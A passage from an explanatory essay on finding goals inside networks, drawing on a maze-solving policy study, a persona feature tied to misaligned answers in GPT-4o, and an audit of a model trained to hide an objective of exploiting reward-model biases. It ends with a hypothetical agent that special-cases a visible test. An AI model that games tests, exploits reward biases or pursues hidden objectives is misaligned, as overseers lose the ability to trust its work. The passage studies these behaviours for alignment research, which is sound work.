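Researchers can also look for goals in a network's internal activity. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network trained to guide a simulated mouse through mazes to cheese near the top right corner. They found that eleven of the network's channels (maps of its internal activity) tracked the position of the cheese. Increasing the activity at another position in one of these channels often sent the mouse there, though this gave them only partial control. They concluded that the network had several goals that depended on context, and that it represented these goals redundantly in different parts of the network.

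The experiment shows that the cheese signal helps cause the mouse's movements, which reading the signal alone could not have shown. But it does not show that the signal is a goal, because a mouse that wants cheese and falsely believes the cheese is in a new place would also go there. The edited signal seems closer to a belief about where the cheese is, while the goal is whatever makes the mouse approach that position. An edit that made the mouse avoid cheese, while it still represented the cheese's position correctly, would be better evidence of a change in its goal.

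Language models raise the same question. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a feature of GPT-4o's internal activity that is associated with toxic characters. Strengthening the feature produced misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced them. The feature could control the model's preferences or its estimate of which character is speaking. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* aims to find a subgoal inside a network, but finding one would likewise not establish the network's final goal.

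*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) studied a model whose objective the researchers already knew. They had trained it on documents describing invented biases of reward models, then rewarded it for exploiting some of those biases. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it. Their methods included interpretability tools, behavioural tests and searches of the training data.

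The model also exploited biases that it had only read about, so new facts about what reward models prefer led to new behaviour that served the same aim. This is better evidence of a goal than an internal feature that responds to descriptions of the biases, because any model that had learned the documents might have such a feature. However, the researchers had deliberately given the model this objective, and an objective that emerged by accident might be less uniform and harder to find.

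Interpretability tools face a similar identification problem. Researchers usually train a *probe*, a small model that predicts something like the position of the cheese from a network's activity. Richens and colleagues point out that this can leave unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, in the probe or in the two together. They also warn that a common check, editing a supposed belief and seeing whether the agent adapts sensibly, can be circular. Sensible adaptation is evidence of a world model only if the agent reliably adapts to changed circumstances, and an agent that can do so must already have a causal world model.

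Interventions are most informative when researchers measure the agent's predictions as well as its actions. Suppose editing a feature makes the billing agent write a special case for the visible test. If the agent now also predicts that the special case will pass the hidden tests, the edit probably changed a belief. If it still predicts that the special case will fail but writes it anyway, the edit more plausibly changed its goals, though it might also have damaged the link between the agent's predictions and its actions. Giving the edited agent different instructions would help separate these cases. A false belief about the hidden tests should affect every task that depends on them, including one where the agent only has to report whether another programmer's repair will pass.
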